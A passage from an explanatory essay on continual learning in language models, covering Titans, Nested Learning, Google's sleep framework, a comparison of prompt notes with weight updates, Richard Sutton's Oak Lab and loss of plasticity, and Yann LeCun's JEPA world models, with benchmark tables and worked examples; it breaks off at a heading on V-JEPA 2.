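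Adapters solve the two-task problem in the same way as the extra weight in the example, and they have the same difficulty because something has to decide which adapter to use. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) found in *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models* that most replay-free methods rearrange adapters or learned prompts, often by picking one to suit the input. Merging the adapters into a single model avoids the choice but tends to leave the model less able to learn.

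Progress in this area has been smaller than one might expect from the number of papers. *Memory Is Not the Bottleneck* (2025) reports that many leading methods for learning new categories one after another perform little or no better than simple replay, while taking much more training time and memory.

### Test-time training and Titans

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while the model is in use. In the version that Yu Sun and colleagues published in 2024, part of the model is a small network that serves as a memory. As the model reads, it turns each token into a key and a value, which work like a label and its contents. A training step then adjusts the memory to produce the value more accurately when given the key. Later, the model retrieves information by running a query through the memory. Ordinary training, before release, sets the memory's starting weights and teaches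 the model to produce keys and values from which the memory can learn quickly.

Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google extended this idea in *Titans* (2025). Their memory changes more when the input is surprising, and they measure surprise by the size of the training step that the input calls for. If M is the memory's weights and S is a running total of recent surprise, the update is:

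S_new = η × S_old − θ × gradient

M_new = (1 − α) × M_old + S_new

The first line carries over some of the surprise from earlier steps, so the memory also records what comes just after an unexpected event. The second line lets old content fade. With α at 0.01, about 37% of an old entry remains after 100 steps. The model sets α, η and θ based on the input. Titans combines this memory with ordinary attention over a short recent window and a set of fixed tokens that hold general knowledge about the task.

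*Decision Titan* (2026), which adapts Titans to reinforcement learning from recorded data, lists the forgetting gate and momentum (the surprise carried forward) as Titans' additions to the 2024 method. It notes that both improved performance on language tasks with long-range dependencies. Outsiders found the original results hard to check because Google had released no code and had left several design choices unclear, so an independent team reimplemented Titans in *Titans Revisited* (2025).

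Titans' memory returns to its starting weights when the context ends, so it isn't continual learning in Patel's sense. Behrouz himself made this point later in 2025, when he and other colleagues classed test-time training as a form of in-context learning.

### Nested Learning

A transformer's memory has, in effect, two speeds. Its attention layers take in the current input immediately but lose it at the end of the context. Its feed-forward layers, which hold much of what the model learned in pretraining, don't change after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares the result to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones, and proposes a memory with a speed between these two.

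The proposal replaces each feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks that learn at different speeds. Each block has its own interval C. The update rule, for a block with weights θ, is:

- If the number of steps so far is a multiple of C, subtract from θ the sum of the corrections from the last C steps, each multiplied by a learning rate.
- Otherwise, leave θ unchanged.

Suppose three blocks update every 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the fast block changes 100 times, the middle one ten times and the slow one once. The fast block adapts and forgets quickly, while the slow one keeps what remains valid over a long period. When one block overwrites something, another may still have it. Training before release sets the starting weights of all the blocks together, so a block can also recover knowledge it has lost.

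The full design, called Hope, puts a modified Titans memory in front of this chain. The modified memory updates the layers that produce its keys, values, learning rates and forgetting rates as it processes input, whereas those layers stay fixed in Titans.

In one test of the idea, Behrouz and colleagues copied the trained feed-forward weights from Meta's Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights into the new blocks and continued pretraining on 15 billion tokens. They then gave the models categories of text to learn in sequence, such as 150 kinds of customer request. On all three datasets, Hope was more accurate than plain in-context learning, elastic weight consolidation and a method that uses a separate external learner.

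The paper also reports a test in which models learned two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the input, first separately and then one after the other. Kalamang has very few speakers. When the second language followed the first, the score for plain in-context learning fell almost to the level the model reached from pretraining alone. Hope with three extra levels of memory did nearly as well on the pair as in-context learning had done on each language separately. The score rose with each added level, which makes this the best evidence in the paper for the multi-speed idea.

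In the second kind of test, they trained small models from scratch and compared average accuracy over eight standard tests of language and common sense:

| Design | 760 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| Test-time training | 49.4% | 55.6% |
| Titans | 51.7% | 56.8% |
| Hope | 52.3% | 58.0% |

The paper reports 47.3% for test-time training at the smaller size, but that method's eight scores average 49.4%. Hope scored 0.6 points higher than Titans at the smaller size and 1.2 points higher at the larger. Its lead over the transformer grew from 2.2 points to 4.7, which is encouraging, but two small sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the larger models were also trained on more than three times as much text.

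The transformer was far better at exact recall. It scored 61.4% at finding one of several facts planted in 16,000 tokens, compared with 14.8% for Hope and 8.2% for Titans. A version of Hope that kept ordinary attention scored 60.8%, so the multi-speed blocks neither helped nor hurt much on this task. Removing those blocks from the main design lowered reasoning accuracy by 0.8 points, about as much as removing any of several other parts.

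Behrouz and colleagues regard catastrophic forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network with limited capacity has to drop something to make room. They don't claim to have solved it. Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the two-weight model forgot task A even though it had room for both tasks.

### The sleep framework

In the multi-speed design, knowledge can be lost when all the blocks that hold it change at once, as all three blocks do at step 1,000 in the example above. Google's sleep framework adds a stage in which the model stops taking in new material and moves recent learning into slower weights before the faster ones change. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework in full. Behrouz and Mirrokni announced it on 27 October in Google Research's *The sleep framework*, but the first version of the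 paper had been public since September 2025, so the announcement was not a sudden breakthrough.

The first half, memory consolidation, runs whenever a faster block is due to update:

1. Compute the block's new weights, but don't apply them yet.
2. Make a copy of the model that uses the new weights, and give the next slower block a small set of fresh weights, similar to a LoRA adapter.
3. Train only the fresh weights, until the copy behaves like the model did before the update.
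4. Apply the update, clear the temporary weights that the faster block had collected in earlier rounds, and switch on the fresh ones in the slower block.

Step 3 is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce another's behaviour. The old model is the teacher and the copy is the student. The training maximises this quantity, averaged over text that the student writes:

(1 − α) × imitation reward − α × divergence from the teacher

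The divergence measures how far the student's probabilities for each next token are from the teacher's. Behrouz and colleagues found that matching probabilities wasn't enough, because the student had the knowledge but used it poorly. So they also show the student the start of a passage the teacher wrote and reward it for finishing the passage similarly. Part of the reward is 1 if the meaning is the same and 0 otherwise. The other part is lower the more tokens would have to change to match the teacher's ending. If a ten-token ending has the right meaning but differs in two tokens, and the parts count equally, the reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

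Consolidation applies the freeze-and-add remedy on a schedule. The number of rounds is limited, because the spare weights are in the model from the start and each round of sleep unlocks some of them.

The second half is dreaming, in which the model writes its own training material. Given new information, it generates several passages, with unrelated knowledge mixed in at random. The system keeps the passages that look most useful, plus a few at random, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy does better on the task than the original, its passage gets a reward of 1, and the model learns to write more passages like it. Most of this comes from SEAL, a 2025 method from researchers at MIT.

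The clearest test of the whole system asked models questions about passages they had trained on but could no longer see:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Sleep, complete | 48.9% | 46.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model almost nothing it could use. SEAL produced most of the improvement, and sleep added a further 2.2 points with one passage and 3.0 points with 200. Without dreaming, most of the gain disappeared.

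The other results look similar. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, sleep raised the score of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B from 73.8% to 79.2%. The best rival method reached 76.6%, less than one problem behind. On a set of abstract puzzles, sleep scored 80% and SEAL 72.5%. But the test had only eight puzzles, which the experimenters had chosen from those known to be solvable. With five attempts at each, the difference is 32 successes against 29.

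Each training step in Sleep takes about four times as much compute as a step of ordinary fine-tuning, although fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same maths scores.

### When notes are enough and when weights must change

This work on weights is unnecessary if good notes can do the same job. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026), from a team based mainly at UC Berkeley, compares the two approaches directly. It mainly argues that continual learning means becoming more competent as the world changes, and that different kinds of change call for different kinds of update.

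The team tested eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B. GEPA and ACE only rewrite the model's instructions or a playbook. Four others change all the weights through ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or one of two kinds of self-distillation, in which the model's previous version is the teacher. The last two compress material into a small add-on or temporary weights.

One experiment taught the model three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, finance and biology. GEPA, which edits the model's instructions, improved quickly on finance, by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore happen without any change to the weights. All the tasks share one set of instructions, so editing it for one task can make it worse for another. The only method that ended at or above its starting level on all three subjects was one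 of the self-distillation methods.

To test changes of fact, the team collected statements that Wikipedia editors had altered between November 2025 and February 2026, along with a control set of unchanged statements. Reinforcement learning performed best on this test. GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on the control set fell from 0.32 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The self-distillation method that had done best on the three subjects did worse still, falling from about 0.30 to 0.15. The team calls this opposite failure "catastrophic memorizing", because a method that preserves old knowledge struggles to replace it.

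These numbers need some caution because the damage to unchanged facts largely disappeared when the team removed trivial edits from the data and gave partial credit for nearly right answers. Reinforcement learning and the other self-distillation method still learned some of the new facts, while most other methods learned none of them.

The signal in the third experiment was weak and changed over time. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the following month. The prompt methods and reinforcement learning got worse at predicting later years, while self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy. But each year had only 50 test reports, and random guessing would get at least 31 of 50 (62%) right about 6% of the time.

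In the last experiment, agents carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it to a message. Notes in the form of a playbook helped here, raising a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful runs took an 8-billion-weight model from 0% to 40.0% on the same chains. These results don't show which approach is better, because the models were different. Both approaches were close to failing entirely on ten-step chains.

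The Berkeley team concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most of these situations. Its results suggest that notes are enough when the lesson is a reusable procedure the model can apply as written, and that weights have to change when the model must build up a skill over many examples or retain several skills that would interfere with one another in a single set of instructions.

It is doubtful that this holds for the strongest models. The team mostly used one small model with its reasoning mode switched off, and Epoch AI's board-game results suggest that more capable models take better notes and learn more from them. If notes keep improving with scale, fewer tasks will need lasting changes to the weights. Tests of whether a system has absorbed new information are also immature. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* argues that existing tests don't show whether a model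 can combine a new fact with what it already knew, or use it when it is only indirectly relevant.

### What the sequence of papers shows

Later methods build on earlier ones. Titans added surprise and forgetting to test-time training, Hope put Titans in front of a multi-speed memory, and the sleep framework added consolidation between the speeds and borrowed dreaming from SEAL. Each new method beat the previous one by a point or two on most tests. SEAL made the largest improvement, about 15 points over a model that hadn't trained on the material, by having the model write its own lessons.

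Some of this continuity exists because Behrouz was an author of three of the papers, but other groups have been moving in the same direction. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, a separate paper from May 2026, has the model process its context several more times before dropping it, and tests this on synthetic tasks and fairly small models. Behrouz and colleagues discuss at least 15 papers on self-distillation from the first five months of 2026, two of which target learning from new experience or demonstrations. One of the 15 found that self-distillation could reduce performance on unfamiliar problems by up to 40%. Many groups are working on variations of one idea, as we would expect if progress is granular.

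None of these papers shows its method at frontier scale. The largest model whose weights any of them changes has 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of the 175 billion in GPT-3, from 2020. No frontier lab has publicly said that its released models use test-time training, a multi-speed memory or sleep to keep learning. In the October announcement, Google described deployed LLMs as "largely static". Companies do use adapters, but mainly to customise a model once rather than to let it learn continuously.

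### Why a large insight could still come

This evidence is limited because labs choose what to publish. Google has good reason to publish methods it doesn't expect to rely on, and a lab that found a much better way for models to learn after deployment would probably keep it secret. Published research might then look like a series of small steps until the lab released something much better.

The history of reasoning models supports this objection up to a point. By 2022, researchers had published ways for models to learn from their own successful reasoning, with modest results. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without publishing its method, and the model scored much higher on maths and programming than its predecessors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described how it had trained it. If continual learning followed a similar course, there would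 be a noticeable jump in what products can do, and whoever got there first would have a lead of months.

Small-scale gains may also fail to carry over to large models. Many designs have beaten the transformer at around a billion weights, but the transformer is still the standard. If Hope and sleep also fail to scale, then the missing ingredient hasn't been arriving in steps, and the problem is as open as Patel thinks. But there is some evidence that forgetting gets milder as networks grow, including a 2021 paper in Branwen's list, *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*. A method that is mediocre at 8 billion weights might therefore work well in a much larger model.

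Gradual progress in research could also have a sudden effect. A company that lets a model's weights change for each customer has to store separate weights and repeat its safety tests, so it has little reason to do so until the result is clearly better than notes. Published methods could improve by a point or two at a time for years without changing any product. Then one more small improvement could make the switch worthwhile, and users would see several years of progress at once. The size of that jump would depend on how good notes have become by then, and they improved a good deal in 2026.

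## Richard Sutton and Oak Lab: agents that never stop learning

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, wants to replace the LLM recipe, whereas most people who say that LLMs lack continual learning want to add it to them. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, for his work on reinforcement learning. He thinks a machine should learn nearly everything by acting and seeing what happens, for as long as it runs. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such a machine.

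In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast interview from that summer, Sutton called LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, but he put fluent language at "20 percent or a quarter" of intelligence. That figure isn't based on a measurement, but it shows how much he thinks is missing.

### The argument against imitation

In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argues that an LLM learns to imitate what people wrote in various situations, which teaches it what a person would say rather than what would happen. He also says that intelligence requires a goal, and he doesn't count predicting the next token as one because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, no reply is better than another, so the model has nothing to check its beliefs against. A reinforcement learner can check its beliefs, because the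 right action is the one that earns reward. When asked, an LLM can predict what the user will probably say next, but if the user says something else, it doesn't adjust, so it isn't surprised in Sutton's sense.

The point about goals fits a model that has only been pretrained, but by 2025 developers were also training the leading models with reinforcement learning. Patel pointed out that one had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a model has, in some way, the goal of finding a proof. But he said maths is a special case, because it means working out the consequences of known rules, whereas a machine has to learn the consequences of acting in the physical world.

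Sutton argued in June 2026 that generative AI cannot evaluate its own outputs and is therefore incapable of real discovery, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Stated that broadly, the claim is wrong, because LLM-based systems have solved long-open mathematical problems. Exempting maths saves part of the claim, since a proof checker can verify whether the system has succeeded. But plenty of other work can also be checked, for example with software tests or laboratory measurements, and reinforcement learning can use those checks too.

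Sutton's point about surprise holds for a model's weights but not for its behaviour. A model that runs a program and gets an error message changes what it does next, and by the autumn of 2026 the leading models were using their own notes to improve at an unfamiliar board game. Javed answers that new context changes the model's state but not the model, which already learned in training how to respond to such a state. So the disagreement is about how much new material a fixed model can handle through context. Sutton and Javed think it is too little, for reasons that are more about the world than about LLMs.

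### The big world hypothesis

In a talk summarised by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii, 2023), Javed defined the big world hypothesis. It holds that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best way to act in it. The agent has to approximate, and an approximation that suits one part of the world will be poor in another. It should therefore tune its approximation to its current situation and keep learning as that situation changes.

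Sutton considers this obvious because the world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds cannot each hold a full model of the other. More computing power may not help much. One reason, given in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that it also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail, so there is more to model. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) develops a formal version of the hypothesis in which an agent is limited, whatever its capacity, because it is part of the world it has to model.

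For the same reason, Sutton calls training on synthetic data "a big mistake". A program that generates data is small, so the world it generates is small. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation. Generating the right practice data would take someone who knew a great deal about echolocation, but a drone that learned from its own flights wouldn't need that person. Sonya Huang, one of the Sequoia interviewers, objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with the road and correcting the simulator, and that few problems justify hiring such a team. His point about cost is fair, but it gets weaker as AI agents become able to do the engineering.

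The rival view is the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, models' internal representations converge on a shared picture of reality as the models grow. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* argues that if this is right, an agent trained on a rich enough range of simulated worlds should work in the real one without further learning.

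The big world hypothesis is almost certainly true in a weak form, since no model can know the preferences of a client it has never met. But the weak form doesn't show that weights have to change, because notes can record a client's preferences. Sutton's case also depends on the claim that changing the weights does something notes can't. He says it builds new concepts, and that this should happen more than once. Javed mentions people who can't walk after losing the sense of where their limbs are, and who learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. It is hard to imagine anyone doing that from notes. But it is unclear how many jobs require this kind of learning, and a fixed model with good notes could probably do most of the others.

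### Loss of plasticity

A network that keeps learning can suffer from both catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity, the gradual loss of its ability to learn anything new. The two-weight model in the previous section forgot task A but learned task B perfectly, so it had not lost plasticity. A network that had lost plasticity would do badly on task B, even if it remembered task A well.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a Nature paper that Sutton co-wrote, demonstrated the problem in several settings. One was a long series of tasks made from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses, and 1,000 kinds gave about half a million possible pairs. The network trained on 1,200 images per task, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones.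 The tasks didn't get harder, so any fall in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse.

Another experiment ruled out forgetting as the explanation. An 18-layer network learned to recognise five kinds of image, then ten, and so on up to 100, while continuing to train on the old kinds. At each stage Dohare and colleagues compared it with a fresh network trained from scratch on the same images. The earlier training helped at first but began to hurt after 40 kinds, and at 100 the network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one.

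The result that matters most for Sutton's programme came from a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its training algorithm, PPO, has also been used to train LLMs on human feedback. The robot did worse and worse when the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. Even with constant friction, it improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. A reinforcement learner's data changes whenever its own behaviour changes, so it has to keep learning from new data even in a fixed world.

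Part of the cause is that some units stop learning. A unit in these networks outputs zero if the sum of its weighted inputs is negative. If that happens on every example, its incoming weights get no training signal and stop changing, and the unit is called dead. In a test with 800 successive tasks based on handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units died. With Adam, a popular training algorithm whose variants developers use for LLMs, about 60% did. The surviving units also tended to become redundant, and the weights kept growing, which slows learning. Researchers haven't settled on one cause. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites papers that attribute the problem to dormant units, spectral collapse or the curvature of the training objective.

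These experiments are weaker evidence about LLMs. Dohare and colleagues wrote that a systematic study of LLMs would cost too much. The loss of plasticity was milder in larger networks, but it still occurred in the largest one they tried on the digits. They also noted that it may not appear at all over a small number of tasks.

### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how much each weight contributed to an error. The Nature paper's remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a slow turnover of units. After each ordinary training step, it does the following in every hidden layer:

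1. Add one to each unit's age and update its utility, a running estimate of how much the unit matters to the next layer. The new utility is 0.99 times the old one plus 0.01 times the unit's current contribution, which is the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights.
2. Count the units older than a set age, multiply by a very small replacement rate, and add the result to a running total.
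3. When the total passes 1, take the least useful of those older units, give it new random incoming weights, set its outgoing weights to zero, reset its age and utility, and subtract 1 from the total.

For example, a unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.4, −0.2 and 0.2 contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If its utility was 0.300, it becomes 0.301. In the experiment with 100 kinds of image, the last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so about one unit was replaced every 200 steps. A new unit's outgoing weights are zero, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. The age limit gives it time to become useful, since otherwise its utility of zero would make it the next to be replaced.

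The method removed the loss of plasticity in the experiment with 100 kinds of image and did best on the ImageNet pairs. With a small penalty on large weights added, it also kept the robot walking. This standard penalty alone maintained learning on the ImageNet pairs over 5,000 tasks. But the 18-layer network already used the penalty and still lost plasticity, so the new method adds something beyond it.

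None of these experiments tested whether the network remembered material it had stopped training on. Sutton told Sequoia that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", and his cure adds a separate step size for each weight, which sets how far each correction moves it. Most weights would barely move, so new examples wouldn't overwrite what they store. This alone wouldn't have stopped the two-weight model from forgetting task A, because task B trains only w₁, which task A also needs. The model would still have forgotten A as it learned B, only more slowly. It would also need a new unit, which is why Sutton wants to use both methods together.

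### The OaK architecture

OaK is Sutton's design for a complete agent. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk he gave at a 2025 AI conference, lists three special features. All the components learn continually. Each weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. And the agent keeps creating its own abstractions in five steps, which a household robot can illustrate:

1. Construct a feature, such as "the door is open".
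2. Set a subtask based on it, which is to get the door open.
3. Learn an option, the field's term for a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop. Here the robot goes to the door, turns the handle and stops once the door is open.
4. Learn a model of the option, such as that it takes ten seconds and leaves the robot in the doorway.
5. Plan with that model, combining "open the door" with other options without considering each motor command.

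The results feed into new features, so the abstractions can build on one another. Because rewards may be rare, the agent also learns a value function, which estimates how well things are going. In chess, capturing a piece raises this estimate at once, which reinforces the move long before the game ends.

Much of this doesn't exist yet. According to the blogger galtay's notes on a 2025 version of the talk, Sutton said that some of the eight parts seemed done, some would be done if continual deep learning and learned step sizes worked, some had to wait for the rest, and for some he had "lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". He told Sequoia that continual deep learning is almost the most important step because it unlocks everything else. If so, one advance could make several others possible, and progress might look sudden after years of little to show. The parts without a specific proposal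 make that less likely.

Sutton also said that no system in the field learns a model of its world and then plans with it, though he allowed that there might be an odd counterexample. One counterexample is MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned models of board games and Atari games and planned with them. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend.

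### Why not start from an LLM?

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that general methods that improve with more computation, such as search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Many people cite the essay in support of scaling up LLMs. According to MIT's student newspaper, *The Tech* (2026), Sutton told an audience at MIT that LLMs are both an example and a counterexample of the lesson, because they use enormous computation but also depend on what people have written.

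Patel's main reply was that pretraining is a good starting point for learning from experience. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. Suppose a task takes 20 correct steps in a row, with ten choices at each. A system choosing at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it learns nothing. A model that has learned enough from human text to choose correctly 80% of the time succeeds about once in 87 attempts, and reinforcement learning can build on that.

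Sutton agreed that nothing in principle prevents starting with human knowledge, but said that in practice it has always turned out badly. He speculated that people get locked into it. His favourite example only partly supports this. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned from human games first and beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Less than two years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero surpassed it without using human games. The program that started with human knowledge reached a top level first, and DeepMind didn't stay locked into that approach for long.

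By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. Javed told Sequoia that any amount of pretraining is fine and that he objects only to models that stop learning afterwards. He also accepted that Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, already does a limited form of continual learning by updating some models' weights with data from many users at once. He complained that one user can't teach their own copy something specific. But he doesn't think developers could add Oak Lab's methods to an existing model. He thinks they would have to train a new one from the start, so that it learned how to learn along with everything else.

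In a follow-up essay transcribed in StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, which were worth burning even though they will run out. He expected LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's vision. On this view, Sutton's design is the best one but AGI doesn't require it, and by the time his ingredient arrived, AI systems would already be able to do the research to develop it quickly.

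### Oak Lab so far

BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the company's "holy grail" as an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed said this is impossible with current technology, since just storing a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts, but that it could be possible in five to ten years. Sutton reasoned that hardware efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives a 100-fold improvement, so an agent that runs on 2,000 watts today would be enough. That improvement would take about ten years. Over five years it would be only about tenfold, and the agent would have to run on 200 watts today. Reaching the target would come close to the case in which Greenblatt expected vastly superhuman AI almost at once.

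Oak Lab has shown something much more modest. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Oak Lab's first research post presented NetworkIDBD, a neural-network version of IDBD, Sutton's older algorithm for learning step sizes. Suppose a network predicts tomorrow's temperature from today's temperature and a coin toss. Ordinary training attributes part of every error to the coin, so the coin's weight keeps moving and never settles at zero. IDBD shrinks a weight's step size when successive corrections go in opposite directions, as they do for the coin, and raises it when they go in the same direction. In Oak Lab's tests, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern while ordinary training fitted the noise. As of December 2026, the company doesn't appear to have published a result on a language model or on any task that LLM agents do.

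Javed expects performance to get worse before it gets better, and thinks the big AI companies are too committed to their products to accept that. If he is right, outsiders would see the new method coming, but it would have few competitors when it caught up with LLMs.

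## Yann LeCun and world models as a successor to language models

Yann LeCun wants machines to learn mostly by watching, whereas Richard Sutton wants them to learn by acting. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in November 2025 after 12 years to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. He thinks LLMs lack a world model, meaning an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including as a result of one's own actions. He wants to build a different kind of system with a world model at its core, rather than add one to an LLM.

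### Text as a thin record of the world

LeCun accepts that LLMs are useful. But he said in a lecture that systems that manipulate language fool people into thinking the systems are smart, when they are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Fortune, 2026). In July 2026 he told a conference in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

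In earlier talks he supported this by comparing a child's visual input with an LLM's training data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, which makes about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A large LLM trains on slightly less, perhaps 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, taken from most of the public internet.

This shows that video is a plentiful source of data, but not how much anyone learns from it. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so most of those bytes are redundant. Text is far less redundant because people have selected what was worth writing down. People born blind also develop normal intelligence with far less sensory data, although LeCun can answer that they still touch things and move around.

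He also points to robots and self-driving cars, and I find this evidence more convincing than the arithmetic. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, and a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table the first time someone asks. Companies needed many years and enormous amounts of driving data to build driverless taxis, and no robot can reliably clear the table in a home it has never seen. LLMs' progress in maths and programming hasn't closed this gap, but the gap could have causes other than a missing architecture, such as a shortage of robot data or clumsy hardware.

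### Why not predict video the way LLMs predict text?

If text carries too little information, one alternative is to train a network to predict the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel. LeCun thinks this wastes most of the network's computation. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper he co-wrote, gives the example of a field of grass. Nobody can predict the exact position of each blade, but a network that has to get every pixel right is still trained to do so. In September 2026 LeCun told a computer vision conference that predicting pixels is a false problem, according to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

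LeCun's argument against video generators, that predicting pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant detail, applies less to LLMs. Litman (2026) explains in *The Annotated JEPA* that language is already highly compressed, so predicting tokens wastes less capacity. LeCun instead objects that predicting tokens requires a model of how people communicate, not of physical reality. His case against LLMs therefore depends mostly on what text leaves out about the physical world.

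LeCun set out his alternative to language models in a 2022 position paper. According to 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese article on rival approaches to world models, the paper made world models the foundation of any system that can reason, plan and act in the real world. The psychologist Kenneth Craik had already proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of reality and uses it to try out actions before taking them. LeCun added a proposal for training such a model without predicting pixels.

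### How a JEPA learns

LeCun called his proposal the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a network computes to represent something, and the part of the network that computes it is an encoder. One training step goes like this:

1. An encoder turns an image of the current scene into a vector.
2. A second encoder turns an image of what happened next into another vector.
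3. A predictor takes the first vector and the action that came between the two images, such as a robot's gripper moving 5 cm to the left, and predicts the second vector.
4. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the distance between the predicted vector and the actual one.

If P is the predictor, E and E′ are the encoders, x is an image and a is an action, the loss is:

loss = | P(E(x_now), a) − E′(x_next) |

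For example, if the prediction is (0.7, 0.1) and the actual vector is (0.6, 0.3), the loss is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. Real vectors are much longer. V-JEPA 2 uses about 360,000 numbers for each frame of robot video. The vector doesn't have to include the position of each blade of grass, and training tends to leave it out because it would make the vector harder to predict.

The weakness of this scheme is that the system produces its own target. Suppose both encoders output (0, 0) for every image. The predictor can then learn to output (0, 0) as well, and the loss is always zero even though the system has learned nothing about the images. Researchers call this collapse. A network that predicts pixels can't collapse in this way, because its target is the actual picture.

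Developers have three main ways to keep the encoders from giving the same answer for every input. V-JEPA 2 uses one of them, a second encoder that training doesn't adjust directly. Its weights are a slowly updated average of the first encoder's weights, so the target it produces changes too slowly for the two encoders to settle on the same constant answer. A constant answer would still score perfectly, but in practice training doesn't find it.

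Another way is to add a penalty for vectors that are too alike. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, pushes the vectors for different images towards a bell-curve distribution, which a constant output would fit very poorly. Its loss has one adjustable setting, compared with six in the only earlier method that trained everything together from raw pixels. The model has 15 million weights and takes a few hours to train on one graphics chip.

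The third way is to train the encoder beforehand and then freeze it, which prevents collapse because the targets can't change. Most of the robot experiments below do this.

### How a JEPA plans

A trained JEPA can plan by trying out actions in its predictor. Imagine a gripper and a cup on a line, with a vector that gives their two positions. The gripper is at 0 and the cup is at 1. If the gripper moves right into the cup, it pushes the cup along by one. The user supplies a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into (2, 3). The gripper can move left, move right or stay, so there are nine possible plans of two moves. Four of them are:

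| Plan | Predicted end state | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | (2, 3) | 0 |
| Right, stay | (1, 2) | 2 |
| Stay, stay | (0, 1) | 4 |
| Left, left | (−2, 1) | 6 |

The planner picks the first plan, carries out only its first move, observes the new scene and plans again. Nobody has trained it to push cups, and the same predictor would work with any other goal picture.

A real arm can move in too many ways for the planner to list every plan. It samples several hundred at random, keeps the best, samples new ones close to those, and repeats this about ten times. Long plans are much harder because there are more possibilities to search and prediction errors build up with each step. With three choices per move, ten moves give 59,049 possible plans. Some tasks also require moving away from the goal at first. If the gripper starts on the wrong side of the cup, it has to go around,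 and a planner that predicts only one or two moves ahead will find only worse positions.

### V-JEPA 2

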